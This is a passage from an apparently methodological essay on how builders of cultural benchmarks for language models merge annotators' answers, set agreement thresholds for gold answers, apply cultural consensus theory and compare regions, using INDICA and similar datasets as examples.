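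Local people could do some of this work. For BLEND, Myung and colleagues asked one or two annotators from each country to group variants such as "go to bed" and "sleep" before counting the votes. Where two groupings differ, a local could choose between them without knowing who made them. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) used this method for a different task, labeling messages from educators. An independent expert judged 855 anonymous pairs of labelings, most of which compared a human's labeling with a model's.

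Another approach is to go back to the annotators. *Susu Box or Piggy Bank* (2024), which compares everyday knowledge in Ghana and the United States, collected free answers, then had annotators rate them, and finally had annotators choose among several options. In a second round like this, INDICA's builders could have asked the northerners who wrote "silk" whether cotton was suitable too. This would have added paid hours to an already long survey, although the builders could have limited the round to answers that partly overlap.

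Builders can publish their merge decisions, whatever method they use. For *Perceptions of research participation among underrepresented groups*, three investigators kept a dictionary of the raw terms they had placed under each heading, such as "project" under "study", and a fourth reviewed it. *Updated Australian category norms for neuropsychological and cognitive testing* comes with both the raw and the cleaned data, so a reader who objects to a merger can undo it. Madhusudan and colleagues describe a final dataset that gives each region's gold answer and marks each pair of regions that agrees. A reader can use it to recalculate agreement between regions under another matching rule, but would need the original responses to recalculate consensus within a region.

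Builders can also report their results under both a loose and a strict rule. INDICA's override table comes close to this, showing universal agreement on 75 of 106 questions by the looser count and 49 by the stricter one. But the 75 includes any mistakes GPT-4o made, so the reviewers would need to apply the loose rule themselves before anyone could attribute the whole difference to the choice of rule.

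## Setting the threshold for agreement within a region

After merging the answers, the builder has to decide how many annotators must agree before an answer becomes gold. INDICA requires four of five. Its 611 questions and five regions make 3,055 question-region pairs, of which 1,630 (53%) have a gold answer. The West has gold answers to 354 questions, Central India to 348, the North and the South to 326 each, and the East to 276.

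Madhusudan and colleagues kept the 515 questions that have a gold answer in at least one region and dropped the other 96. They calculated each region's rate of consensus over those 515 and got 54% for the East and 69% for the West. Over all 611 questions, the rates are 45% and 58%. The lower rates are more useful to someone planning a new survey, who has to write the questions and pay for the answers before knowing which questions will get no gold answer.

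### The chance of reaching four of five

Whether a custom gets a gold answer depends partly on which five people the builder happens to recruit. Madhusudan and colleagues don't work out how much, but the calculation is short if the five are a random draw from the region and answer independently. Let p be the share of the region's people who would give a particular answer. The chance that all five annotators give it is p⁵. The chance that exactly four do is 5p⁴(1 − p), since any one of the five could be the exception. The answer therefore becomes gold with probability

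5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

When 80% of a region shares a custom (p = 0.8), which is the level a four-of-five rule seems to require, the probability that at least four of five annotators report it is 0.41 + 0.33 = 0.74. The rule therefore misses the custom about one time in four. A three-of-five rule would detect it 94% of the time, and a unanimity rule only 33%.

The rule can also produce a gold answer that much of the region doesn't share. The table below covers questions with two possible answers. The first figure in each cell is the chance that the more common answer becomes gold, and the second is the chance that the less common one does.

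| How the region divides | Three of five | Four of five | Five of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 99%, 1% | 92%, under 0.1% | 59%, under 0.1% |
| 80% and 20% | 94%, 6% | 74%, 0.7% | 33%, under 0.1% |
| 70% and 30% | 84%, 16% | 53%, 3% | 17%, 0.2% |
| 60% and 40% | 68%, 32% | 34%, 9% | 8%, 1% |
| 50% and 50% | 50%, 50% | 19%, 19% | 3%, 3% |

When a region divides evenly between two answers, one of them still gets at least four of the five annotators' votes 37.5% of the time. This is false consensus, in which the annotators agree although the region does not. A model that gives the other, equally common answer then gets no credit. Requiring unanimity would reduce the figure to 6%. A three-of-five rule always produces a gold answer when there are only two to choose from, so it doesn't test for consensus on such questions.

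The risk falls as the number of possible answers grows. If a region divides evenly among three answers, one of them reaches four votes 14% of the time. Questions with two natural answers therefore need the most care. INDICA has some of these, such as the seed question of whether people usually visit friends and relatives unannounced or are expected to give notice.

INDICA's overall pass rate is not a reliable guide to how widely people share its customs. The rate was 53% of the question-region combinations, which is what we would expect if every question had an answer shared by exactly 70% of each region, the minimum agreement set in the prompt that generated the topics. But in that case only about 14 of the 611 questions would fail in all five regions, and 96 did. Some questions must be much harder to agree on than others in every region, perhaps because their wording allows many different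 answers.

The yield also can't show how much of the consensus is false. Suppose that in one region 90% of people share an answer to 58% of the questions, and opinion on the rest is so scattered that no answer gets four votes. The yield is 53%, and nearly every gold answer is one that 90% of the region shares. In another region, 90% share an answer to only 29% of the questions, and people are evenly divided between two answers on the rest. The yield is again 53%, but only half the region would give half of the gold answers.

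The vote counts would help tell these regions apart. In the first, 64% of the gold answers would have all five votes, compared with 40% in the second. INDICA's final dataset, as Madhusudan and colleagues describe it, leaves these counts out. Adding them would require no further annotation and would let users apply a stricter threshold themselves.

### What more annotators buy

If four of a region's five annotators choose an answer, the usual 95% interval for the share of the region that would choose it runs from 28% to over 99%. At a true share of 28%, four or more votes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper limit, four or fewer votes would be equally rare. The interval narrows to between 44% and 97% with eight votes of ten, and to between 56% and 94% with 16 of 20, which is the only one of these three results that rules out an evenly divided region. Five votes of five are still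 compatible with a share of 48%.

The next table shows how often an answer passes if the builder recruits more people and keeps the threshold at 80%.

| Share who give the answer | 4 of 5 | 8 of 10 | 16 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 93% | 96% |
| 80% | 74% | 68% | 63% |
| 70% | 53% | 38% | 24% |
| 60% | 34% | 17% | 5% |
| 50%, with either of two answers passing | 37.5% | 11% | 1% |

With 20 annotators, false consensus on evenly divided questions almost disappears, but a custom that 80% of people share also passes less often than it did with the smaller group. In a larger group, the share of votes tends to be closer to 80%, but it still falls just below the threshold nearly half the time. A builder who quadruples the number of annotators may therefore get fewer gold answers, although each is better evidence of a shared custom.

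A larger group also makes a lower threshold safer. If 14 of 20 votes are enough, a custom that 80% of the region shares passes 91% of the time, and an evenly divided region produces a gold answer 12% of the time. Both rates are better than those for a threshold of four of five. A threshold of seven of ten gives 88% and 34%, which is a smaller improvement.

Judging an answer near the halfway mark takes far more people. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) used examples from two older datasets for which only three of five annotators had agreed on whether one sentence follows from another. It collected 100 new labels for each example to estimate how opinion was distributed. Three votes of five are compatible with a true share anywhere from 15% to 95%. Even 60 votes of 100 leave an interval of 50% to 70%, barely enough to show a majority.

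Anyone who reuses INDICA's method with more annotators should check the threshold for agreement. The formula in its prompt for GPT-4o requires four votes whenever there are five or more responses. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest recruiting five or more people per region in their instructions for applying the method to China. With ten people, the formula would accept an answer that only four of them gave, and an answer that half the region shares would pass 83% of the time. Madhusudan and colleagues also describe the threshold as four-fifths, so they probably intended a share rather than a fixed count.

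More annotators may not be available. Chiu and colleagues chose five for CulturalBench partly because Prolific had fewer than 30 active annotators from places such as Bangladesh.

### When annotators are not independent

All these calculations assume that the annotators are a random draw from the region. If a region divides evenly between two customs but 80% of its Prolific users come from one side, that side's answer becomes gold 74% of the time. Recruiting 20 people from the same pool wouldn't help, because the pool itself is skewed.

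INDICA also used the same five people for every question in a region. This doesn't change the average chance of false consensus, but it makes the errors occur together. Suppose a region consists of two equally large communities that give different answers to 100 questions. If the builder recruits five new people for each question, about 37 or 38 of the 100 will get a gold answer. If the same five people answer every question, there is a 37.5% chance that at least four of them come from one community, in which case all 100 questions get a gold answer, and otherwise none do.

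*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined a related problem in planning statistical tests on human ratings. When its simulations accounted for how each rater behaved across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for one dataset and from 9 to 20 for another. This suggests that a calculation that treats every vote as independent will overestimate the reliability of small groups. The figures themselves are for comparing systems and don't translate into a number of annotators for a gold answer.

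### Producing an answer and approving one

CulturalBench applies the same four-of-five rule as INDICA to a different task. INDICA's annotators answer from memory, while CulturalBench's verifiers see a question with four options written by someone else and tick every option they consider correct. Chiu and colleagues began this step with more than 3,000 questions and kept 1,696, so the rule removed over 40%.

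The same threshold means less when annotators tick answers on a list than when they write their own, because approving an answer is easier than producing it. Suppose people in a region eat with both chopsticks and spoons. Asked to name one utensil, 60% say chopsticks and 40% say a spoon, so chopsticks have a 34% chance of getting at least four votes out of five and the spoon has a 9% chance. Shown a list, 90% tick chopsticks and 80% tick the spoon, and the chances rise to 92% and 74%. The results differ because people tick whatever they accept as true of their region, but answer an open question with what comes to mind first.

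A list also allows people to agree without knowing the answer. If five people each pick one of four options at random, some option gets at least four votes on one question in 16. They could agree far more often if they guessed in the same way. Chiu and colleagues found that a program could choose the right option 40% of the time without reading the question, by picking the option most closely associated with the country's name. A person who doesn't know the custom might similarly pick whatever sounds most typical of the country. The option to say "I don't know" should reduce this guessing.

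If most verifiers of a rejected British or American question said they lacked the relevant knowledge, Chiu and colleagues put the question to the narrower group it concerned, such as residents of Wales. Recruiting different verifiers can thus get a rejected question accepted without lowering the threshold.

*Macaron* (2026), a benchmark covering 20 cultural contexts, shows its verifiers the options but hides which one the original annotator marked as correct. Three native verifiers per context answer every question independently, and the majority answer is used. All three chose the same option on 91% of the questions on average, ranging from 87% for South Africa to 95% for China. INDICA's annotators, who had no options to choose from, reached four-of-five agreement much less often. The format can't explain the whole gap because the questions also differ, but consensus rates from the two kinds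 of task still aren't comparable.

Approval is weakest as evidence when people can see which answer is expected. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, highlighting GPT-4's suggestions greatly increased unanimous labeling and also changed which labels were accepted. The researchers accepted a label if at least three of five workers applied it, and the accepted labels overlapped much more with GPT-4's when the workers had seen its suggestions. A stricter threshold would not have solved the problem, because the suggestions pushed all five workers toward the same labels.

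### Rules for removing errors

Some datasets use votes to check answers that already have other support. For *RegioZH*, the regional annotators wrote questions about local expressions and checked the meanings in dictionaries, encyclopedias and news articles. Three experts in Chinese linguistics who had not written any of the questions then voted to retain, revise or remove each of the 2,750 items. An item was dropped only if a majority voted against it, and 2,607 (95%) remained.

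The option to revise probably saved many items. The experts' kappa of 0.76 uses an expected chance agreement of 0.5, which under the standard formula means that at least 29% of their votes were not for the most common verdict. Only 5% of the items were lost, so many of those votes were probably requests for revision.

*JuICE* is much stricter. It tests whether language models can find cultural and linguistic errors in longer texts, so its gold answers are passages marked as wrong. Each text had two annotators, and a passage was kept only if both agreed it was wrong, whether one of them or a model had marked it first.

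In an invented example, three reviewers each spot a flawed item 70% of the time and wrongly object to a sound one 10% of the time. If removing an item takes two objections, 22% of the flawed items survive and the builder loses 3% of the sound ones. If one objection is enough, only 3% of the flawed items survive, but the builder loses 27% of the sound ones. Requiring two objections is reasonable for *RegioZH*, whose answers had already been checked against reference works. *JuICE* has no similar check for a judgment that a scene feels wrong to a local reader.

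A stricter threshold can also change what kind of material a dataset contains. In *JuICE*, validators approved 64% to 87% of the errors that another person had found, depending on the country and language. The rate was lowest for American texts, where 70% of the human-found errors in the final dataset required cultural or social interpretation. It was highest for Bengali texts about Bangladesh, where only 36% did and many errors were plain language mistakes. The Korean and Indonesian results don't fit this pattern neatly, but it makes sense that a second person would confirm a wrong word more readily than a wrong connotation. If so, requiring unanimity would remove more of the subtle errors.

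Removing these errors can also affect scores. If a model flags a real error that one validator rejected, the flag counts as a false alarm. The paper calls its annotations "conservative" and says they don't cover every error. A low score for precision (the share of a model's flags that are correct) may therefore be partly due to the threshold.

### Weighing wrong answers against lost questions

A wrong gold answer penalizes correct responses every time someone uses the benchmark. Dropping a question because too few annotators agree makes the benchmark smaller and wastes the annotators' work. In INDICA, 47% of the combinations produced no gold answer, and the work on them cost roughly $1,300 to $4,300 at the stated rate of pay. Dropping questions can also distort the picture of a region, because the dropped questions tend to be the ones on which its people differ.

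To compare the two drawbacks, suppose a builder has 100 questions for one region. On 60 of them, 90% of the people share an answer, and on the other 40, people split evenly between two answers.

| Rule | Gold answers that 90% share | Gold answers that only half share | Shared customs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 59 | 40 | 1 |
| Four of five | 55 | 15 | 5 |
| Five of five | 35 | 2 or 3 | 25 |

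Raising the threshold from four votes to five removes about 12 doubtful answers and loses about 20 good ones, which is worthwhile if a doubtful answer does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a lost question. Lowering it from four to three recovers four good answers and adds 25 doubtful ones, which is worthwhile only if a doubtful answer does less than about a sixth as much harm as a lost question.

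The balance depends heavily on the questions. If only 10 of the 100 questions divided the region evenly, requiring unanimity would be worthwhile only if a doubtful answer did more than nine times as much harm as a lost question. A small pilot survey can give some idea of how often the questions divide the region. If it produces many unanimous answers rather than many three-to-two splits, the builder can probably use a looser rule.

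A benchmark that ranks models on one accepted answer per question needs a strict threshold, because nobody will review the answer key again before models are scored. A looser threshold is enough for a first draft that local experts will check, or for questions whose answers are supported by a reference work. Builders who need a gold answer from every region should be wary of requiring unanimity, because disagreement within any one region eliminates the question, and the losses compound as regions are added.

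Builders can also add a second round of annotation instead of relying on a single threshold. They could accept answers with five votes, drop those with three or fewer, and put questions whose top answer got exactly four to five new people, keeping the answer if at least four of them also give it. An evenly divided region would then produce a gold answer 12% of the time instead of 37.5%, while a custom shared by 90% of people would pass 89% of the time instead of 92%. About a third of the questions would need the second round. The new annotators should answer in their own words, without seeing the earlier answer.

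## Estimating the answer from who agrees with whom

A fixed vote counts every annotator equally, even if one knows the region's customs well and another is mostly guessing. Romney and colleagues built a mathematical model from their idea that agreement is evidence of knowledge, and it became the basis of cultural consensus theory. A builder can use the model to estimate, from a single table of answers, how much each annotator knows and which answer to each question is correct.

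### Measuring knowledge without an answer key

In the model, an annotator knows the answer to any question with probability D, which Romney and colleagues call the annotator's cultural competence. An annotator who doesn't know picks one of L options at random and is right 1/L of the time. The probability of a correct answer is therefore D + (1 − D)/L. With D = 0.7 and five options, it is 0.7 + 0.3/5 = 0.76.

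Nobody can observe D directly, but anyone can count how often two annotators give the same answer. Annotators i and j both know the answer with probability DᵢDⱼ, and then they match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and a random guess matches whatever the other person said 1/L of the time. So

P(match) = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L.

If M is the share of questions on which the two match, rearranging gives the product of their competences:

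DᵢDⱼ = (L × M − 1)/(L − 1).

One pair of annotators gives only the product of their two competences, and a product of 0.21 could come from 0.7 and 0.3 or from 0.42 and 0.5. Three annotators are enough to work out each competence separately. Suppose A, B and C answer 200 yes-or-no questions.

| Pair | Matches | Share | Product of competences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 121 | 60.5% | 0.21 |
| A and C | 121 | 60.5% | 0.21 |
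| B and C | 109 | 54.5% | 0.09 |

Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives A's competence squared: 0.21 × 0.21/0.09 = 0.49. A's competence is therefore 0.7, and B's and C's are each 0.3, all calculated without using any correct answers.

Real data are noisier than this. With the same competences, the number of matches between B and C could easily fall anywhere from 95 to 123 by chance. With 123 matches, A's competence would come out as 0.44, and with 95 the equations would have no solution. More annotators help because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of people. Three people make three pairs, but INDICA's 25 make 300. No set of competences will fit 300 noisy figures exactly, so Romney and colleagues find the closest overall fit using factor analysis, a statistical method that explains many correlations by a few underlying quantities.

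In a test with 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions, the competences estimated from matches correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the students' actual scores. On two university exams, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.89. All these tests had objectively correct answers, so the results support the arithmetic but can't show whether a set of customs has a single answer key.

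### Weighting the votes

Once the builder has the competences, they can give more weight to the better-informed annotators. On a yes-or-no question, an annotator is right with probability (1 + D)/2 and wrong with probability (1 − D)/2, so each answer multiplies the odds in its favor by (1 + D)/(1 − D). If A says yes, that multiplies the odds of yes by 1.7/0.3 = 5.67. If B and C say no, each multiplies the odds of no by 1.3/0.7 = 1.86, or 3.45 together, because the odds from independent answers multiply. The odds favor yes by 5.67 to 3.45, so A outvotes the other two.

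Those odds give "yes" a probability of only 62%, and a third dissenter as competent as B and C would reverse the result.

Romney and colleagues tried the weighting on four of their students, choosing two strong ones and two weak ones. It gave the correct answer to 37 of the 40 questions. The students split two against two on ten questions, where a simple vote can't decide, and the weighting got seven of those right. Random guessing would get seven or more right about one time in six, so this result is only weak evidence for the weighting.

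When there are more options, people who are guessing seldom choose the same answer, so agreement between B and C is better evidence that they know it. Under the model's assumptions, each annotator who gives an answer multiplies its odds against any one rival answer by 1 + L × D/(1 − D). With ten options, this gives a factor of 24 for A's answer and a combined factor of 28 for the answer that B and C share, so the majority wins. But this assumes that guesses are spread evenly across the options, which is false if people all guess whatever sounds typical of the region.

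The model also changes how to interpret a four-of-five vote. The table shows the probability that the majority's answer is correct on a yes-or-no question when all five annotators are equally competent.

| Competence of each annotator | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 99.5% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 86% | 65% |

These figures look much more reassuring than the earlier finding that four votes out of five are compatible with only 28% of a region giving the answer, because the model assumes that every question has one correct answer, which people either know or guess at. It therefore rules out a region that divides evenly between two real customs. If such regions exist, the 99.5% is far too high.

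Romney and colleagues used the same reasoning to work out how many annotators a study needs. Settling at least 95% of yes-or-no questions with 99% confidence takes nine people if their average competence is 0.7, 14 if it is 0.6 and 23 if it is 0.5. Five people with a competence of 0.7 would settle about 84% of the questions, those on which at least four of them agree. Where agreement is high, Romney and colleagues expect six to ten people to be enough.

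Open questions like INDICA's provide more information than true-or-false questions. When Romney and colleagues repeated their general knowledge test with fill-in-the-blank questions, each one was about as reliable as five true-or-false questions. The builder still has to apply a matching rule before measuring agreement, and must not count two blank answers as a match.

### Testing for a single culture

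Besides one answer key for everyone, the model requires annotators to answer independently, apart from the knowledge they share, and each person's competence to be the same on every question. Independence fails if several annotators picked up the same mistake from a film, and constant competence fails if someone knows a lot about weddings and little about farming. Romney and colleagues found in simulations that the method tolerated fairly large differences in difficulty between questions, but they advise against relying heavily on the answer to any particular question. This is a problem for a benchmark that scores models one question at a time.

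If the assumptions hold, competence alone should explain who agrees with whom. Factor analysis gives each underlying factor an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the pattern of agreement that factor explains. The usual rule is that the first eigenvalue should be at least three times the second and nobody should have negative competence, which would mean disagreeing with the others more often than a guesser would.

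Romney and colleagues applied the test to people in a Guatemalan town who had sorted 27 diseases in two ways. When they sorted the diseases by whether they were contagious, the first factor explained 69% of the variation and the second 8%, and the average competence was 0.82. Many writers had assumed that the hot-cold distinction was a shared belief in Latin America. However, when people sorted the diseases by whether each needed hot or cold medicine, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative values.

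A failed test doesn't necessarily mean there are two cultures. Romney and colleagues checked whether the 12 people with positive values might have a hot-cold key of their own, but those 12 didn't fit a single key either. The townspeople may have had no shared answers on the subject.

Passing the test also doesn't rule out a second culture. Suppose two equally large groups of equally competent people answer yes-or-no questions, and the groups' answer keys differ on a quarter of the questions. The ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second equals the share of questions on which the keys agree divided by the share on which they differ. Here the ratio is 75/25, or exactly three, which is just enough for the two groups to pass as one culture.

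The three-to-one rule is best treated as a rough guide, because data that fail the test can still give good answers. In *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, McCoy and Prelec (2017) applied a version of the theory to eight sets of answers on subjects such as state capitals, art prices and skin lesions. Four of the eight had ratios between 2.6 and 2.8, but McCoy and Prelec report that the version performed well on those four.

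### Looking for regional keys

To test whether region affects the answers, a dataset builder can fit a single answer key to all annotators and use their fitted competences to predict how often each pair should match. If regional customs matter, the residual (the observed share of matches minus the predicted share) will be positive for pairs from the same region and negative for pairs from different regions.

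A hypothetical version of INDICA illustrates this. Each of the five regions has its own answer key and five annotators, each with a competence of 0.8. Any two keys agree on 59% of the questions, roughly the rate that Madhusudan and colleagues found between regional gold answers. The questions are open-ended, and for simplicity, wrong guesses never match any other answer.

| Pairs | Number | Observed matches | Predicted from one key | Residual |
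|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same region | 50 | 64% | 42% | +22 points |
| Different regions | 250 | 38% | 42% | −4 points |

The first eigenvalue is still more than six times the second, so these data easily pass the test for a single culture even though every region has its own key. The regions are immediately visible in the residuals. Fitting one key also underestimates the annotators' competence, at 0.65 instead of 0.8, because a one-key model can represent regional differences only as ignorance.

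In *When there is more than one answer key*, Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues (2008) found two sets of beliefs, and so two answer keys, about heavy bleeding after childbirth in Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh. One set was associated with traditional birth attendants and the other with professionally trained ones. In *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh*, Sibley, Hruschka and colleagues (2009) describe how the groups differed. They asked 149 people 234 yes-or-no questions about the signs, causes and treatment of bleeding.

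Sibley and colleagues first fitted a single answer key to the 135 lay women and traditional attendants, leaving out the 14 trained attendants. The first eigenvalue was 5.5 times the second, and the average competence was 0.59. By the matching formula, two people with that competence should agree on 67% of the questions, and unrelated pairs did agree at that rate. The lay women and the traditional attendants did not differ significantly on any question.

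The trained attendants differed significantly from the lay women on 20 questions and from the traditional attendants on 15. For three of these questions, the table gives the share of each group who answered yes.

| Question | Trained attendants | Traditional attendants | Lay women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do malevolent spirits cause life-threatening bleeding? | 0% | 78% | 84% |
| Does a retained placenta cause life-threatening bleeding? | 100% | 30% | 45% |
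| Must a woman bleed after birth to get rid of old blood? | 29% | 95% | 92% |

The answers about spirits are consistent with two opposing keys, but on the retained placenta, only the trained attendants had a settled answer. A separate key for the lay women would probably give "no" as the answer, although 45% of them said yes. Builders who fit several keys should therefore report how certain each answer is. Otherwise, a divided group will look like one that firmly holds the opposite belief.

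The significant differences cover less than a tenth of the questions. Adding 14 people who differ so little would probably not have lowered the eigenvalue ratio much, and all 149 might have passed as one culture. About three-quarters of them blamed spirits for life-threatening bleeding, so a single key would almost certainly have marked the doctors and midwives wrong on that question. The true number of differences is probably higher than 20, because Sibley and colleagues required very strong evidence for each one to avoid false positives across so many comparisons. With only 14 trained attendants, only the largest differences could meet that standard.

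They knew beforehand which groups to compare. When a builder doesn't, later versions of the theory can find the groups from the answers. *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014) presents a version for answers on a continuous scale, and *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) presents one for ordered categories. In the continuous version, each person answers from exactly one of one or more keys, and competence measures how closely the person follows that key. The analysis estimates the keys, group membership and everyone's competence together. *Consensus Analysis for Populations With Latent Subgroups* (Anders, Alario and Batchelder) describes CCTpack, software for this analysis.

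The builder of a regional benchmark could use such a model to check the regional boundaries, because it groups annotators without using region labels. If the South's annotators split into two groups, or those from the East and West shared a key, the builder would have reason to redraw the boundaries. But with five annotators per region, a group might have only two or three people, which is a very weak basis for a separate key. The assumption that everyone follows exactly one key also fits some people poorly. Someone who grew up in Kolkata and now lives in Chennai may follow one city's customs at weddings and the other's at work.

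Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, point out that the theory also treats every question separately. Answers about wedding gifts therefore provide no information about housewarming gifts, and the theory works poorly when most people have answered only a few questions. Their version uses a neural network's representation of each item to carry information between similar items. They report that it predicts the degree of consensus better and works with sparse data. This method has a drawback for a benchmark of language models, because some gold answers would come partly from a model of the kind being tested, and perhaps nobody in the region gave them.

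### Language models as members of a culture

Romney and colleagues' formulas apply only to answers in separate categories. *Cultural consensus theory*, a later guide by Romney's coauthor Weller, describes an informal version that gives similar information with fewer assumptions. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) compared language models with people using a related procedure, based on correlations between people's ratings instead of matches between their answers.

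The study used World Values Survey answers from people in ten countries, covering 12 subjects from religion to trust. Ten language models were also prompted in six different ways to answer as people from each country would, giving 60 sets of model answers per country. The researchers then fitted one answer key to the people's answers and another to the models' answers, and counted how often the two keys agreed. To measure how uniform each group's answers were, they calculated the share of variation explained by the first factor. The last column of the table shows the models' share minus the people's. In each cell, the first figure is for the five countries with more ethnic diversity and the second is for the five with less.

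| Subject | Questions on which the keys agree | Extra uniformity of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100%, 80% | +17, +18 points |
| Perceptions of corruption | 80%, 88% | +23, +12 points |
| Science and technology | 36%, 48% | +20, +15 points |
| Happiness and well-being | 44%, 36% | −3, −31 points |

On religion and corruption, the models' answers mostly matched the people's but varied less. On science and technology, they also varied less but usually centered on different answers. Pothugunta and Lalor conclude that models can match a country's consensus without reproducing the variety of opinion behind it.

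Some of the extra uniformity probably comes from the design. The 60 sets of answers are far from independent, because five of the ten models belong to the Qwen family and each model answered under six prompts. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

The survey also fits the theory poorly. Romney and colleagues excluded personal preferences, and people don't know or guess a correct answer when asked how happy they are. Pothugunta and Lalor also ignored the minus sign on negative values when scoring competence, so a respondent who consistently disagreed with everyone else could get a high score. In the original theory, many negative values indicate that no single answer key applies.

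The rate at which the models' key matched the people's did not differ significantly between the more and less diverse countries on any subject. With five countries in each group, the comparison could have detected only a large difference. It also used one key per country, so it couldn't show whether the models matched some regions or ethnic groups better than others.

In another analysis, Pothugunta and Lalor analyzed the people and the models together. People had the highest average competence on several subjects, including happiness and trust, but some models scored higher on others. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that a higher score means closer agreement with the majority and should not be taken as better knowledge. For example, if 60% of people give the most common answer to each question, the average person matches it 60% of the time, while a model that has learned only the most common answers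 matches it every time.

### When the majority is wrong

In Romney and colleagues' test of general knowledge, most of the 41 students wrongly thought that the star of the film *Spartacus* was called Burton, and weighting their answers produced the same error. The method can select a minority's answer if that minority does well on other questions, but it cannot correct the error when the competent people are wrong too.

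McCoy and Prelec instead ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. One of their examples is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). Suppose 65% of people say yes and expect, on average, that 80% of others will too. The other 35% say no, but they know the mistake is common and expect, on average, that 70% will say yes. The average prediction is 76.5% for yes. Only 65% said yes, so "no" is more popular than people predicted, and a rule from McCoy and Prelec's earlier work selects it.

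The idea is that a majority for an answer is weak evidence if even more people would have chosen that answer had it been correct. McCoy and Prelec built a statistical model around this idea and tested it on seven studies covering state capitals, art prices, skin lesions and trivia. They report that it performed well against other models, including a version of cultural consensus theory. In all seven studies, the researchers could check the answers against a record, such as an asking price or a biopsy.

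The rule can fail on questions about customs when the correct answer is whatever the majority does. Suppose 80% of families in a region give new parents clothes and 20% give money, but people overlook the minority and predict 90% for clothes. Money is then more popular than predicted, so the rule would make it the gold answer to a question about the most common gift. The rule could still help where annotators are mistaken about what their neighbors do, or about a fact such as whether tinted windows are legal. But a builder couldn't tell these cases from the gift example by the percentages alone.

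For a regional benchmark, predictions may be more useful as a warning that a region is divided. If four of five annotators say "clothes" but expect only half of their neighbors to say the same, the four votes may well overstate how much the region agrees. The builder should allow for people's tendency to expect others to answer as they do. In one study, students willing to walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign predicted that 61% of other students would agree to do it, while unwilling students predicted 30%. McCoy and Prelec, who cite the study, argue that this tendency needn't be a mistake, since a person's own answer is some evidence about everyone else's. Because of this tendency, an annotator who says "clothes" but expects half the region to disagree gives fairly strong evidence of a second custom.

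## Measuring agreement between two regions

The simplest way to compare two regions is to count how often their gold answers match on questions where both have one. Madhusudan and colleagues did this for all ten pairs of INDICA's regions, using their strict matching rule. North and Central India agreed most often, on 68.3% of their shared questions, followed by West and Central (65.0%) and North and West (63.7%). South and East agreed least often, on 60.1%. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that North and Central India agree because they are neighbors with similar languages, and that South and East are culturally further apart.

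These explanations are plausible, but the highest and lowest rates are only 8.2 points apart, and nine of the ten pairs are within five points of each other.

### How much a few points mean

An average pair of regions shares about 220 questions. If those are a random sample of the questions the builders could have asked, an agreement rate of 63% has a 95% margin of error of about 6.4 points. The margin for the 8.2-point gap between the top and bottom pairs is about 8.9 points, so the true gap could be from slightly below zero to about 17 points.

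Even that overstates the evidence for a difference, because these two pairs were picked as the highest and lowest of ten. If all ten pairs had the same true agreement rate and the measured rates varied independently, the highest would still exceed the lowest by about ten points on average. The measured rates share regions and questions, so they tend to rise and fall together, which narrows the expected gap. With a correlation of 0.3 between them, the expected gap would be about 8.4 points, almost exactly what INDICA found. Some pairs of Indian regions are probably closer than others, but these rates aren't precise enough to rank them. For a three-point gap to exceed its margin of error, each pair would need roughly 2,000 shared questions.

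The table of human overrides gives a pooled rate of 59.1%, but the lowest published rate for any pair is 60.1%. A pooled rate can't be lower than every rate that goes into it, so the two sets of figures must come from different versions of the data. The published pair rates average between 62% and 64%, which means the versions differ by three to five points, as much as most of the gaps between pairs.

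Choosing a different five people per region would also change the rates, though perhaps not by much. Suppose that in two regions with identical customs, 90% of people share an answer to each of 60 questions, and people split evenly between two answers to each of another 40. If each region has five annotators and a gold answer requires four to agree, about 56 questions get a gold answer in both regions, and the answers match on about 53 of them (95%). If INDICA's questions are similar, the choice of annotators explains only a small part of the gap between 63% and full agreement. Asking five new people in each region, as suggested for the East, would test this.

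The rates also leave out more than half of the dataset, because on average both regions in a pair have a gold answer for only 220 of the 515 questions. A custom that people follow all over India is more likely to get four votes in both regions than one that varies from town to town. The questions that are counted may therefore make the regions look more alike than they are.

Finally, some matches happen by chance. One INDICA question is whether people open gifts in front of the giver or later, and two unrelated regions would agree on a question like that half the time. If a fifth of the shared questions had two equally likely answers, and unrelated regions never matched on the rest, the chance rate would be 10%. Correcting for chance would then lower a raw rate of 63% to (0.63 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 59%.

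### Pairing individual annotators

A builder can keep the divided questions by comparing individual annotators' answers instead of gold answers. With five annotators in each region, each question gives 25 pairs, with one annotator from each region. The answers below are invented.

| Question | Region A | Region B | Gold answers | Matching pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do guests bring? | sweets 5 | sweets 3, fruit 2 | B has none, so the question is left out | 15 of 25 |
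| What color do mourners wear? | white 4, black 1 | white 4, black 1 | agree | 17 of 25 |
| What do hosts serve first? | tea 4, coffee 1 | coffee 4, tea 1 | disagree | 8 of 25 |

The pairings show that the two regions partly agree about guests, which is not visible in the gold answers. But the pairings need a baseline, because disagreement within a region also produces mismatches. Both regions give the same mix of answers about mourning, yet eight of the 25 pairings fail to match because one person in each region disagrees with the others there.

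Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, deal with both chance and the baseline. They designed their measure for replications, in which a second group of people labels the same items as the first, and the two groups can just as well come from two regions. It resembles kappa but is built from disagreements:

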